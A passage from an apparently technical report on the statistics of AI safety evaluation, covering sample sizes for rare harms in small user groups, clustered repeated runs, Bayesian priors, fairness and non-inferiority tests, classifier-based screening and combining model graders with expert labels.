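So far, every case has come from the group in question. A developer who draws users at random needs far more of them, roughly the number of cases needed divided by the group's prevalence. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. To find 2,995 such users, enough to rule out a harm rate of 0.1% if none experiences a failure, a developer would need to draw about 4.3 million users at random (2,995 ÷ 0.0007).

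| Harm rate to rule out | Users from the group | Users to draw at 0.07% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 427,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.3 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42.8 million |

These are averages, so a draw may include somewhat fewer people from the group than expected. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 2,995, the developer would need to draw about 4.4 million users. Each user counts as one case, so the grader has to review everything that person did during the period of the claim, not just one conversation.

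Only about 0.01% of messages show these signs, so finding 2,995 of them would require sampling about 30 million messages. The developer only has to grade the 2,995, but first has to identify them among the 30 million, which is itself difficult.

A small service may not have enough users in the group. With 100,000 weekly users and the same prevalence, about 70 people a week belong to it. If the developer reviews all 70 and finds no failure, it knows that the harm rate for those people that week was zero, but the result only gives an upper bound of 4.2% for similar people in the future. The developer could collect cases over many weeks, provided that it doesn't change the system in the meantime and doesn't count repeat users as separate people.

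Prevalence also helps in choosing the limit. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how often that kind of request occurs in real use to estimate exposure. A developer can do the same for a group. In a service with 100 million weekly users, a group that makes up 0.07% of users has 70,000 members. At a harm rate of 1%, 700 of them experience a failure every week, compared with 70 at 0.1% and seven at 0.01%. If the failure is a clumsy answer, 700 may be acceptable, but if it is encouragement to stop taking antipsychotic medication, even 70 is a lot, and the developer needs the 4.3 million users or another kind of evidence.

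### Repeated and related cases

Developers who can't find enough real users often write a few dozen scenarios and run each one several times, since a model's answers vary. This easily produces many cases, but runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models. No run failed in 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations. A few combinations accounted for most of the failures, and several prompts failed all three times.

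Statisticians measure this similarity with the *intracluster correlation*, ρ. At zero, two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios. At one, they always have the same result. If every scenario has m runs, the variance of the observed harm rate is larger than it would be for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. Suppose a developer runs 50 scenarios ten times each and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 runs have an effective sample size of about 91.

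It is tempting to put 91 into the formula for the upper bound. Kaur advises against this, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and the exact bound is defined for a whole number of independent cases. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own probability of failure and those probabilities follow a beta distribution. For 500 runs without a failure, the choice matters a great deal:

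| Treatment of 500 clean runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| As 500 independent cases | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.5 | 2.0% |
| As 91 independent cases | 3.2% |
| As 50 independent cases (ρ = 1) | 5.8% |

In this example the shortcut is too pessimistic, since ten runs have a fair chance of exposing a scenario that fails only occasionally. But a developer who ignores the problem gets the figure in the first row, which is too low by a factor of more than three if the model is right.

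A clean result also provides no information about ρ, because if nothing fails, no one can tell whether failures would have clustered. The developer has to get ρ from another source, such as an earlier version of the system that sometimes failed.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used school mathematics problems to test whether this kind of borrowing works. Many of the problems were variants of the same template with different names and numbers, and ρ for these variants was about 0.74. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.24 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu then widened the intervals using a ρ estimated from a separate set of questions, which raised that figure to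 between 93% and 98% for tests that used several variants per template.

The value of ρ does not carry over from one kind of test to another. For programming tasks from the same code repository, Qiu's estimate was only about 0.04. Neither figure is a safe assumption for conversations with users in crisis. Qiu's results instead support running a pilot on similar cases.

The problem is common in ordinary evaluations. Miller reports that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error tripled when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. The test's 9,622 questions therefore provided only as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. This is equivalent to counting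 roughly three to six times as many independent cases as there are.

Adding scenarios usually helps more than repeating them. At ρ = 0.5, a developer could rule out a harm rate of 1% with 299 clean scenarios run once each, or with 103 run ten times each (1,030 runs). The second option may still be cheaper if a clinician has to write every scenario. Miller's analysis explains why repeated runs help less. They average out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which questions are in the test.

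Repetition is more useful for judging a particular prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, so one run would have misclassified about one prompt in 13. The expected share of runs that fail is the same however many there are, so Broadwater's argument that testing with few runs underestimates the failure rate is doubtful as a general claim. More runs do, however, increase the number of prompts known to fail at least occasionally.

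Reports also need to make clear what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which describes 328 prompts with five sampled responses each. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts, but the card doesn't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the harm rate per response.

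### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each harm rate seemed before the test. Combining the prior with the results gives a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is after it. The developer can then say that, given the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the harm rate is below the bound. People often wrongly interpret a confidence interval this way.

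For pass/fail results, the usual prior is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), with an average of a/(a + b). After k failures in n cases, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the prior works like earlier cases added to the real ones. If a is 1 and no case fails, the 95% bound is approximately 3/(n + b), as if the developer had run b more cases without a failure. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, Richard Browne credits this "Bayesian Rule of Three" to Jovanovic and Levy.

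| Prior | Average harm rate before testing | Clean cases needed to rule out 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally plausible | 50% | 298 |
| Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior | 50% | 191 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 200 |
| Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 0 |

In the last row, the extreme case, the developer starts out so confident that no testing is needed. Statisticians use the priors in the first two rows when they want the prior to have little influence on the result, yet one requires about 100 more cases than the other. With hundreds of failures, the two priors would give nearly the same result, but with none, the choice of prior affects the result considerably.

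Because of this disagreement, *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a prior based on what is known instead of one meant to express ignorance. It also argues for reporting the whole posterior, because a cautious upper bound can mislead anyone who uses it in a further calculation. After 299 clean cases, for instance, the Beta(1, 1) prior gives an upper bound of 0.99% but an average of 0.33%. Someone planning how many counsellors a service needs would expect about 33 failures in the next 10,000 conversations, rather than the 99 implied by the upper bound.

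Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Beta(1, 1) prior because they want error bars to reflect the benchmark results and not strong beliefs about the model. This is a sensible default for a developer's claim about its own product, because outsiders can accept the result without sharing the developer's optimism. The prior gives almost the same answer as the exact bound, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

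Kaur uses Bayesian reasoning to account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% (unsafe) or 0.5% (acceptable). Each clean case multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, so 458 clean cases cut those odds to a tenth. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and both rates start out equally likely, the developer should release only after 915 clean cases. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the developer needs 9,204 clean cases.

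The number of tests needed also depends on the starting odds. By Kaur's formula, a developer who starts out believing that "acceptable" is ten times as likely as "unsafe" needs 458 clean cases, half as many as one who starts from even odds. That belief might come from experience with earlier versions or with other groups of users. But if it comes from the system's record with the average user, the developer is assuming that the small group is much like everyone else, which is what the developer set out to test.

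## Detecting that a small group fares worse than others

A developer can check whether a small group fares much like other users by comparing its harm rate with theirs. This usually takes more cases than putting an upper bound on one group's rate, because the difference may be small and chance affects both rates.

### Comparing two harm rates

The *null hypothesis* is the claim that the tester tries to disprove, in this case that the two groups have the same harm rate. The tester divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone tends to produce. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the result is statistically significant if the difference is more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. When the true rates are equal, this happens 5% of the time.

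Suppose 46 of 1,140 conversations with the small group fail, compared with 23 of 1,140 with other users. The failure rates are 4% and 2%, and the standard error of the difference is 0.72 percentage points. The difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 as a cushion against bad luck. With harm rates h₁ and h₂, the number of cases needed in each of two equal groups is:

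n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

Telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,140 cases per group. Rarer harms take far more, about 23,500 per group to tell 0.2% from 0.1%.

The groups don't have to be equal, and a developer usually has plenty of cases from other users. This is how extra ones help when the rates are 4% and 2%:

| Other users' cases per small-group case | Small-group cases needed | Total cases |
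|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 2,280 |
| 2 | 820 | 2,450 |
| 5 | 620 | 3,710 |
| 10 | 550 | 6,060 |
| 100 | 490 | 49,400 |
| Other rate known exactly | 480 | – |

Once there are about ten conversations with other users for every one with the small group, adding more conversations with other users does little to make the comparison more precise, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few conversations with the small group.

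Even 480 is a low estimate. It applies only if the tester calculates the standard error from the known 2% rate, which is the rate under the null hypothesis. A tester who uses the group's own 4% rate needs about 750 cases. Both figures also rely on the normal approximation. An exact binomial test on 480 cases has only 73% power, so a developer should plan for well over 500.

A developer with a fixed number of cases can turn the calculation around and find the *smallest detectable difference*, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with the stated power. If the rate for other users is 2%, an exact test with 80% power can detect these rates in the small group:

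| Small-group cases | Lowest harm rate detectable |
|---|---|
| 30 | 14% |
| 100 | 7.8% |
| 300 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% |

Very large differences are much easier to find. In the invented example at the start, the harm rate was 20% in the small group and 0.2% for everyone else, and a rule based on the total number of failures in 10,000 random conversations had only 9% power. If the developer can identify the ten or so conversations that come from the small group, one failure among them is statistically significant, because a group as safe as everyone else would have at least one only 2% of the time. This raises the power to about 89% with the same 10,000 conversations.

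### Planning for unequal groups

Statisticians have long done such calculations for clinical trials. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, adapted them to audits of algorithms, where they found little guidance and none on groups of unequal size. Their formula gives the total number of cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/p + σ₂²/(1 − p)] / (τ − U)²

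Here p is the share of cases from the first group, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two groups' results, each equal to h(1 − h) for a group with harm rate h. The auditor expects a disparity of τ and will tolerate one of up to U. A higher tolerance requires more cases. If the auditor tolerates a disparity of one percentage point and the true disparity is two, the test needs four times as many cases as it would with no tolerance.

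Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts income from US census data. It predicted a high income for 44% of white respondents and 35% of Black respondents, and detecting that gap takes 855 cases if about half come from Black respondents. Black respondents made up only 7% of the data, so an auditor sampling at random would need about 3,400 cases by the same formula. The formula gives 846,671 cases for another measure, on which the groups differed by only 0.3 points.

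The tutorial also shows that the total number of cases is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its standard deviation. For harm rates of 4% and 2%, 58% of the cases should come from the group with the higher rate. This takes about 60 fewer cases overall than an equal split, but about 150 more from that group. If that group is also the rare one, the developer should usually take more cases from everyone else instead.

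### Groups too small for the usual test

The usual test is unreliable when a group has few members or few failures. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) therefore use two tests in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. They compare the share of a group that receives a favourable decision with the share among everyone else. This comparison uses four counts: favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the difference between the two shares by a standard error estimated from the data.

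If any count is below 30, the method switches to a Bayesian test. The test starts with a flat prior, draws many sets of rates from the posterior and calculates the difference between groups for each set. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the test reports a disparity.

One group in the census data had two members. The Wald interval for its disparity ran from −20.4 to −19.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a sample of two. Both members must have had the same outcome, which makes the group's estimated variance zero. The Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to 48.8 points.

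When harms are rare, the Bayesian test applies even to groups with hundreds or thousands of cases. At a harm rate of 4%, a group needs about 750 cases to produce 30 failures, and at 1% it needs 3,000.

A flat prior is a poor fit for rare harms because its average harm rate is 50%, although Ferrara and colleagues describe the Bayesian intervals as calibrated for any sample size. Suppose other users have a harm rate of 1%, and a group with the same rate has 20 conversations. A single failure is enough to flag the group as faring worse. This happens 18% of the time, although the test's intended rate for this false alarm is only 2.5%. An exact binomial test would require at least two failures, which happens 1.7% of the time. The method allows a prior based on earlier data, and a developer studying rare harms would need one.

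Ferrara and colleagues use the term "resolution limit" for the group size below which no test can detect that a group is disadvantaged. If 90% of the population gets the negative outcome, a group needs at least 35 members, all with that outcome, before the test can detect a disadvantage. If a group of 35 were treated like everyone else, all its members would get the negative outcome about 2.5% of the time. In a smaller group, this would happen too often to count as unusual.

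That example fits loan refusals better than rare harms. If the harm rate elsewhere is 1%, two failures in a group of two would be significant, so a test can detect an extreme disparity in a group of almost any size. Detecting a moderate disparity requires a larger group. So does showing that a group is safer than the rest, which would take about 370 cases without a failure.

A group can be large enough for a significant result to be possible but still too small for one to be likely. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) added a gap of 15 percentage points to simulated data. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant result as "unresolved". When a group is too small to test but there is reason to suspect harm, the paper suggests examining how the system makes its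 decisions and which features it uses.

### An audit with too few patients

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) used simulated patients to test when a method for auditing clinical risk models fails. The models predicted 16 conditions, and the audit compared their errors across 78 subgroups, defined by 15 traits, such as race, income and insurance, and three combinations of traits. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

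According to the paper's text, detecting a five-point difference in error rates with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and no subgroup came close to that size. But the paper's table gives a power of 73% at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the requirement is about 9,500. The table also lists 1.6 points as the smallest detectable difference at 8,000, which can't be right if the test misses a five-point difference 27% of the time. The power figures imply about 5.4 points. These corrections make the shortage worse, leaving the median subgroup with about a thirtieth of the patients it needs.

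The requirement is so high partly because the comparison includes missed cases, and a model can only miss a disease in patients who have it. A developer testing how an assistant responds to suicidal users has the same problem, because conversations in which nobody mentions suicide add nothing to the comparison.

The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points but was not significant for any of the 16 conditions. Roy and colleagues calculated that the smallest gap they could reliably detect for age was 33 points, so the lack of significance could mean either that age made no difference or that the groups were too small to reveal one. For the combination of race and insurance, the smallest reliably detectable gap was 102 points, although two rates can differ by at most 100.

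These thresholds are rough. The gap between richer and poorer areas averaged 54 points, below the calculated detectable minimum of 67, yet it was statistically significant for all 16 conditions. The calculation used only the smallest subgroup for each trait, while the significance test used every subgroup.

### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are equally safe. A confidence interval can show that they are close in safety if it excludes every difference large enough to matter. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends that biologists use confidence intervals for this purpose.

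*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of demographic bias in language models' decisions, found no significant difference in any of 36 planned comparisons after correcting for multiple comparisons. For hiring, the data were precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the margin the researchers had set. For lending and triage, the data were too imprecise to detect or rule out a penalty of that size, so the non-significant results were reassuring only for hiring.

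A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to reject the null hypothesis that the small group's harm rate exceeds the rate for others by at least a fixed margin. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to such tests in drug trials, explains that the whole confidence interval must lie on the acceptable side of the margin. An *equivalence test* applies the same rule in both directions, which the claim "no worse" doesn't require.

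Suppose other users have a harm rate of 2%, the margin is two percentage points, and the developer has 300 cases from the small group. The first test below checks for a difference at the two-sided 5% level. The second compares a 90% confidence interval with the 4% limit, so each end has a 5% error rate.

| Failures in 300 cases | Significantly worse than 2%? | Verdict on the 4% limit |
|---|---|---|
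| 0–6 | No | Below the limit |
| 7–11 | No | Not enough information |
| 12–18 | Yes | Not enough information |
| 19 or more | Yes | Above the limit |

With seven to eleven failures, a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" without having shown that the group is within the margin. If the group's true rate is 4%, the first test misses the difference 46% of the time, while the second wrongly clears the group only 4% of the time. But even if the group's true rate is 2%, the same as everyone else's, the second test clears it only 61% of the time.

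Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, use the same three verdicts (pass, fail and insufficient information) to audit prices. They argue that the burden belongs with the firm because it controls the system. They applied the method to published quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, and all failed. Premiums were $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority areas than in white areas with similar risk. Because the quotes were for a single driver profile and the analysis controlled for only two factors, Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

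The verdicts also depended on the margin. At the insurer with the smallest gap, premiums were about 9% higher in minority areas. That was within the tolerance that allowed a difference of up to 25%, but outside the one that allowed 5% of the average premium.

### Choosing a margin and paying for it

Margins from other fields are often far too generous for rare harms. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of eight points among the 58 trials that set it as a difference between two percentages. With that margin, a group with a harm rate of 9% could count as no worse off than users with a rate of 2%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used two points to judge whether running a model inside different agent software changed its safety scores, on the grounds that a smaller difference was unlikely to affect a decision to deploy it. Two points may be reasonable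 for an overall benchmark score, but if other users have a harm rate of 0.2%, a group with a rate of 2% would fall within the margin despite being harmed ten times as often.

A non-inferiority test needs more cases when the margin is tighter. If two groups of equal size both have a harm rate of 2%, a test with a margin of two percentage points needs about 610 cases per group for 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, and a test with a one-point margin needs about 2,420. At a harm rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the test needs about 12,400 cases per group.

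These figures all assume the groups are equally safe. If the small group's true rate is 2.5% and the other group's is 2%, the test with a two-point margin needs about 1,210 cases per group. That is twice as many as before, even though the half-point difference is well within the margin.

Equivalence tests need even more cases. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated such a test to check whether an AI grader is as reliable as human graders. When the AI grader was equally reliable, it passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

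The burden of proof also affects whether a developer wants more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an "optimist's" test, which presumes that a system is fair, with a "pessimist's" test, which presumes that it is unfair. Under the optimist's test, a developer with few cases from a group may prefer not to collect more, since more data could reveal a problem. In the paper's experiments on 18 datasets, the optimist's score tended to rise with more data, which suggests that this incentive may be weak in practice. But the researchers also trained their models on the extra data, which could have improved the models. A developer who only tests more cases gets no such improvement, so under the optimist's test they still have a reason to avoid further testing.

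## Finding rare users in real conversations

The calculations so far assume that the developer knows which users belong to the small group. In real traffic, someone has to find them, and with millions of users that means running a *classifier*, a program (often a language model) that reads conversations and flags the users who seem to belong. If the group is rare enough, users flagged by mistake can outnumber its members.

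### How many flagged users belong to the group

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of the group's members that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it leaves unflagged. Its *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged users who really are members. This last figure depends on the group's prevalence as well as on the classifier. Here are the numbers for a million users, a prevalence of 0.07% and a sensitivity of 90%:

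| Specificity | Members flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

A specificity of 99% still produces about 16 false flags for every real member. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and OpenAI uses this comparison to explain why it tolerates some false positives.

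Specificity also depends on whether it is measured per message or per user. Suppose a classifier reads one message at a time and wrongly flags 0.01% of messages. If its errors are independent, a user who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). A specificity of 99.99% per message is therefore about 99% per user, which is the worst row in the table.

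Users wrongly flagged as members of the group lower its measured harm rate. If the system fails 20% of members and 0.2% of everyone else, the harm rate among flagged users is 7.9% at a specificity of 99.9% and 1.4% at 99%. Wrong flags also weaken the evidence from a test with no failures. At 99.9% specificity, 299 flagged users without a failure rule out a harm rate above 1% for flagged users, but the rate for the members among them could still be 2.6%.

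Experts can remove the dilution by checking the flagged users and discarding the false flags, which is manageable with 1,629 users. Checking them will not find the 70 members the classifier missed.

### Correcting the estimated prevalence

A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards from the share of users flagged to the group's prevalence. Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. With sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the flagged share F is:

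F = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (F + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example with 99.9% specificity, the classifier flags 0.163% of users and the formula correctly returns 0.07%. If the developer assumes a specificity of 99.85% instead, the estimate drops to about 0.014%, a fifth of the true value. With an assumed specificity of 99.8%, the estimate is negative. A mistake about sensitivity has a much smaller effect. Assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only to 0.079%.

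*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the classifier is barely better than guessing. Here the denominator is large enough, at 0.9, but the numerator is a problem because it is the flagged share minus a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the two are almost equal.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a very large number of labels. Even with about 15,000 labelled users from outside the group, the developer would know the false-positive rate only to within roughly 0.05 percentage points, and the estimated prevalence could be anywhere from 0.014% to 0.126%.

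Researchers often have far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviewers were similar. The specificity estimate comes from 94 labelled pairs, three of which the model got wrong, so the false-positive rate could be anything from about 0.7% to 9%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, and that may be good enough for a common trait, but the estimate would be far too imprecise for a group with a prevalence of 0.07%. The study also sets the estimated prevalence to zero whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%, and a reader could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the trait is absent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

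Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the correction still works with error rates measured once, on a convenient set of labelled cases, even if the trait is much more common in that set than in real traffic. The error rates must be the same in both, which is hard to achieve for specificity because it depends on who the non-members are. A classifier for psychosis may never flag a programming question, but real traffic also contains novelists, psychology students and worried relatives, whom it may flag by mistake. Dobi and colleagues therefore measure the error rates of Pinterest's labelling model on cases drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample.

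### Sampling flagged and unflagged users

*Two-phase sampling* removes the need to know the error rates beforehand. The classifier first screens everyone cheaply. Experts then label one random sample of the flagged users and another of the unflagged users, and the developer scales each result up to the number of users it represents:

members = flagged users × (share of members in the flagged sample) + unflagged users × (share of members in the unflagged sample)

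Suppose experts label 500 of the 1,629 flagged users and 10,000 of the 998,371 unflagged ones. They can expect to find about 193 members in the first sample, which represent the 629 members among all flagged users. The second sample contains 0.7 members on average, and each one found there represents about 100 missed members. The estimated total has a standard error of about 89 members. A simple random sample would need about 89,000 labels, instead of 10,500, to be that precise.

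About half the time, though, the unflagged sample will contain no members. The usual standard error for that part of the estimate is then zero, as it is for a test without failures, so the developer should use the exact upper bound instead. If a sample of 10,000 unflagged users contains no members, the classifier could still have missed up to 299 members, in which case its sensitivity would be 68%.

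Most classifiers produce a score, not just a yes or no, so a developer can make items with higher scores more likely to be labelled. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues multiply each item's number of views by its risk score plus a small constant, so even the lowest-scoring item has some chance of selection. The estimate then divides each labelled item's contribution by its probability of selection. If the scores get worse, the interval widens but the estimate stays unbiased. In production, this weighting made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Relying too heavily on the score can also widen the interval. In a simulation, the interval was 2.9 times as wide when the score was raised to the fourth power as when it was used unchanged.

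Studying the conversations that users complain about, instead of a random sample, can bias the estimate. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated a mild version of this with 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the sample as if it were random. The bias did not shrink as the sample grew, but the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value, so they contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so complaints would have been a poor guide there too.

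### The members whom the classifier misses

A group's harm rate combines the rates for the members whom the classifier flags and those whom it misses:

h = Se × h(flagged) + (1 − Se) × h(missed)

If the classifier's sensitivity is 90%, the group's harm rate could be as high as 10% even if no flagged member ever experienced a failure. Testing more flagged users cannot lower that figure. To claim a rate below 1%, the developer needs either a sensitivity above 99% or evidence about the people the classifier missed.

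The system may well treat the members that the classifier misses worst, because the assistant and the classifier probably respond to the same cues. Someone who writes openly about suicide is likely to get both a flag and a careful answer, while someone who only hints at it may get neither. If the classifier misses 10% of members, and the system fails 5% of flagged members and 60% of missed ones, the group's harm rate is 10.5%, more than twice the rate among flagged members. These rates are invented, but a developer who labels only flagged users can't rule out a failure rate that high among missed members.

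Missed members are hard to find by random sampling because they make up only about one in 14,300 unflagged users. A second, looser cut-off can help. Suppose it picks out another 10,000 users, including 60 of the 70 missed members. Experts would then find about one member for every 167 of these users they label. They would still have to sample everyone else, because the other ten missed members may be the least typical.

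Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, had this problem when estimating the rate of credit card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions in their data were fraudulent, and their model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. They labelled 2.5% of the transactions, favouring those with uncertain predictions. Their 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 92% when every transaction had the same chance of selection. Wu and colleagues suspect that the 39 frauds rated below 1% contributed to this, since a sample without them gives too low a fraud rate and too narrow an interval. The estimates were unbiased because every transaction had some chance of selection, but with so few labels the intervals were still unreliable.

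### Errors in judging harm

After finding the group's members, the developer has to judge how the system treated them. If the developer uses a model grader and harm is rare, false positives can outnumber true ones, as they can with the classifier. Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of those but also 1% of the good responses. The measured harm rate will be 1.09%, about 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of the flagged responses will be harmful.

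Dobi and colleagues therefore write their grader's instructions to prioritize keeping false positives low, as long as sensitivity stays above a minimum. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured harm rate. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a grader with 90% sensitivity would therefore need the correction unless it wrongly fails fewer than about one in 10,000 good responses.

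False positives can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good responses to most users but 2% of those to distressed users, a system that harms 0.1% of both will appear to harm distressed users about twice as often. A grader's error rate can depend heavily on what it is grading. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one model judged whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, and its error rate was 2.3% for films but 21.8% for Amazon products. A developer who compares groups therefore needs the grader's error rate for each group, which requires expert-labelled responses from the small group too.

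A grader that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that recognised about a fifth of the failure patterns in conversations with a transaction agent and reported no failures at all in one batch. The paper argues that a report of zero failures from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate unless humans have also labelled some cases. If human labels had shown that the grader's sensitivity was 20%, a developer could still use the result, but would need about five times as many clean cases as with a perfect grader.

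Asking the same model several times and taking a majority vote is an easy remedy, but Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that it adds little when the votes tend to be wrong on the same cases. They also found that changing the grader can shift scores even if the responses don't change. A developer who upgrades the grader and the assistant together can't tell which upgrade caused a change in the harm rate.

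### Combining a model grader with experts

A model can grade every conversation, but its verdicts are biased. Experts are more trustworthy and can read only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. The model grades N cases, experts label a random sample of n similar cases that the model also grades, and the average gap between them corrects the model's overall rate:

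h = (1/N) Σ gⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

Here g is 1 if the model calls a response a failure and y is 1 if the expert does. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. Its variance has one part for each sample:

variance = σ²(g)/N + σ²(y − g)/n

When N is large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the second part, so the method works well if the model and the experts rarely disagree.

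Suppose the grader marks 18.8% of 10,000 conversations with members of the small group as failures. Experts label 400 conversations and find 80 failures. The grader missed eight of these and wrongly marked three good responses as failures, so it counted 75, five too few. The correction is therefore 5/400, or 1.25 percentage points, which brings the estimated harm rate to about 20%, with a 95% margin of error of ±1.8 points. With the 400 expert labels alone, the margin would be ±3.9 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 1,900 expert labels.

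This works because failures are common in the example. When they are rare, the grader's false positives can add more noise than its verdicts remove. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight, which it chooses from the data. A weight of one gives the original method, and zero ignores the grader. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the weighted version reduces the number of expert labels by a share of roughly R², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and many more machine-graded cases than expert labels, their formulas give:

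| True harm rate | Expert labels needed, original method | Expert labels needed, weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 times as many | 7% fewer |
| 1% | 9% more | 42% fewer |
| 5% | 70% fewer | 73% fewer |
| 20% | 83% fewer | 83% fewer |

At a harm rate of 0.1%, the best weight for the grader is about 0.08, so the method makes little use of it. A different formula wouldn't help much, because Chen and colleagues show that for yes/no verdicts, the weighted method already gets as much out of the grader as any unbiased method can in large samples. A better grader would help more. With its specificity raised to 99.9%, the saving over using experts alone at this harm rate increases from 7% to 43%.

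Kawano and colleagues saw the same pattern when they estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task. With a weak predictor, the original method had a typical error of 0.106. Using labels alone reduced it to 0.082, and tuning the method's weight reduced it to 0.080.

*PPI++* states that its intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone, but this is a large-sample result. If the expert labels include no failures, the estimated weight is zero and the interval again has no width, so the developer is better off with the exact upper bound.

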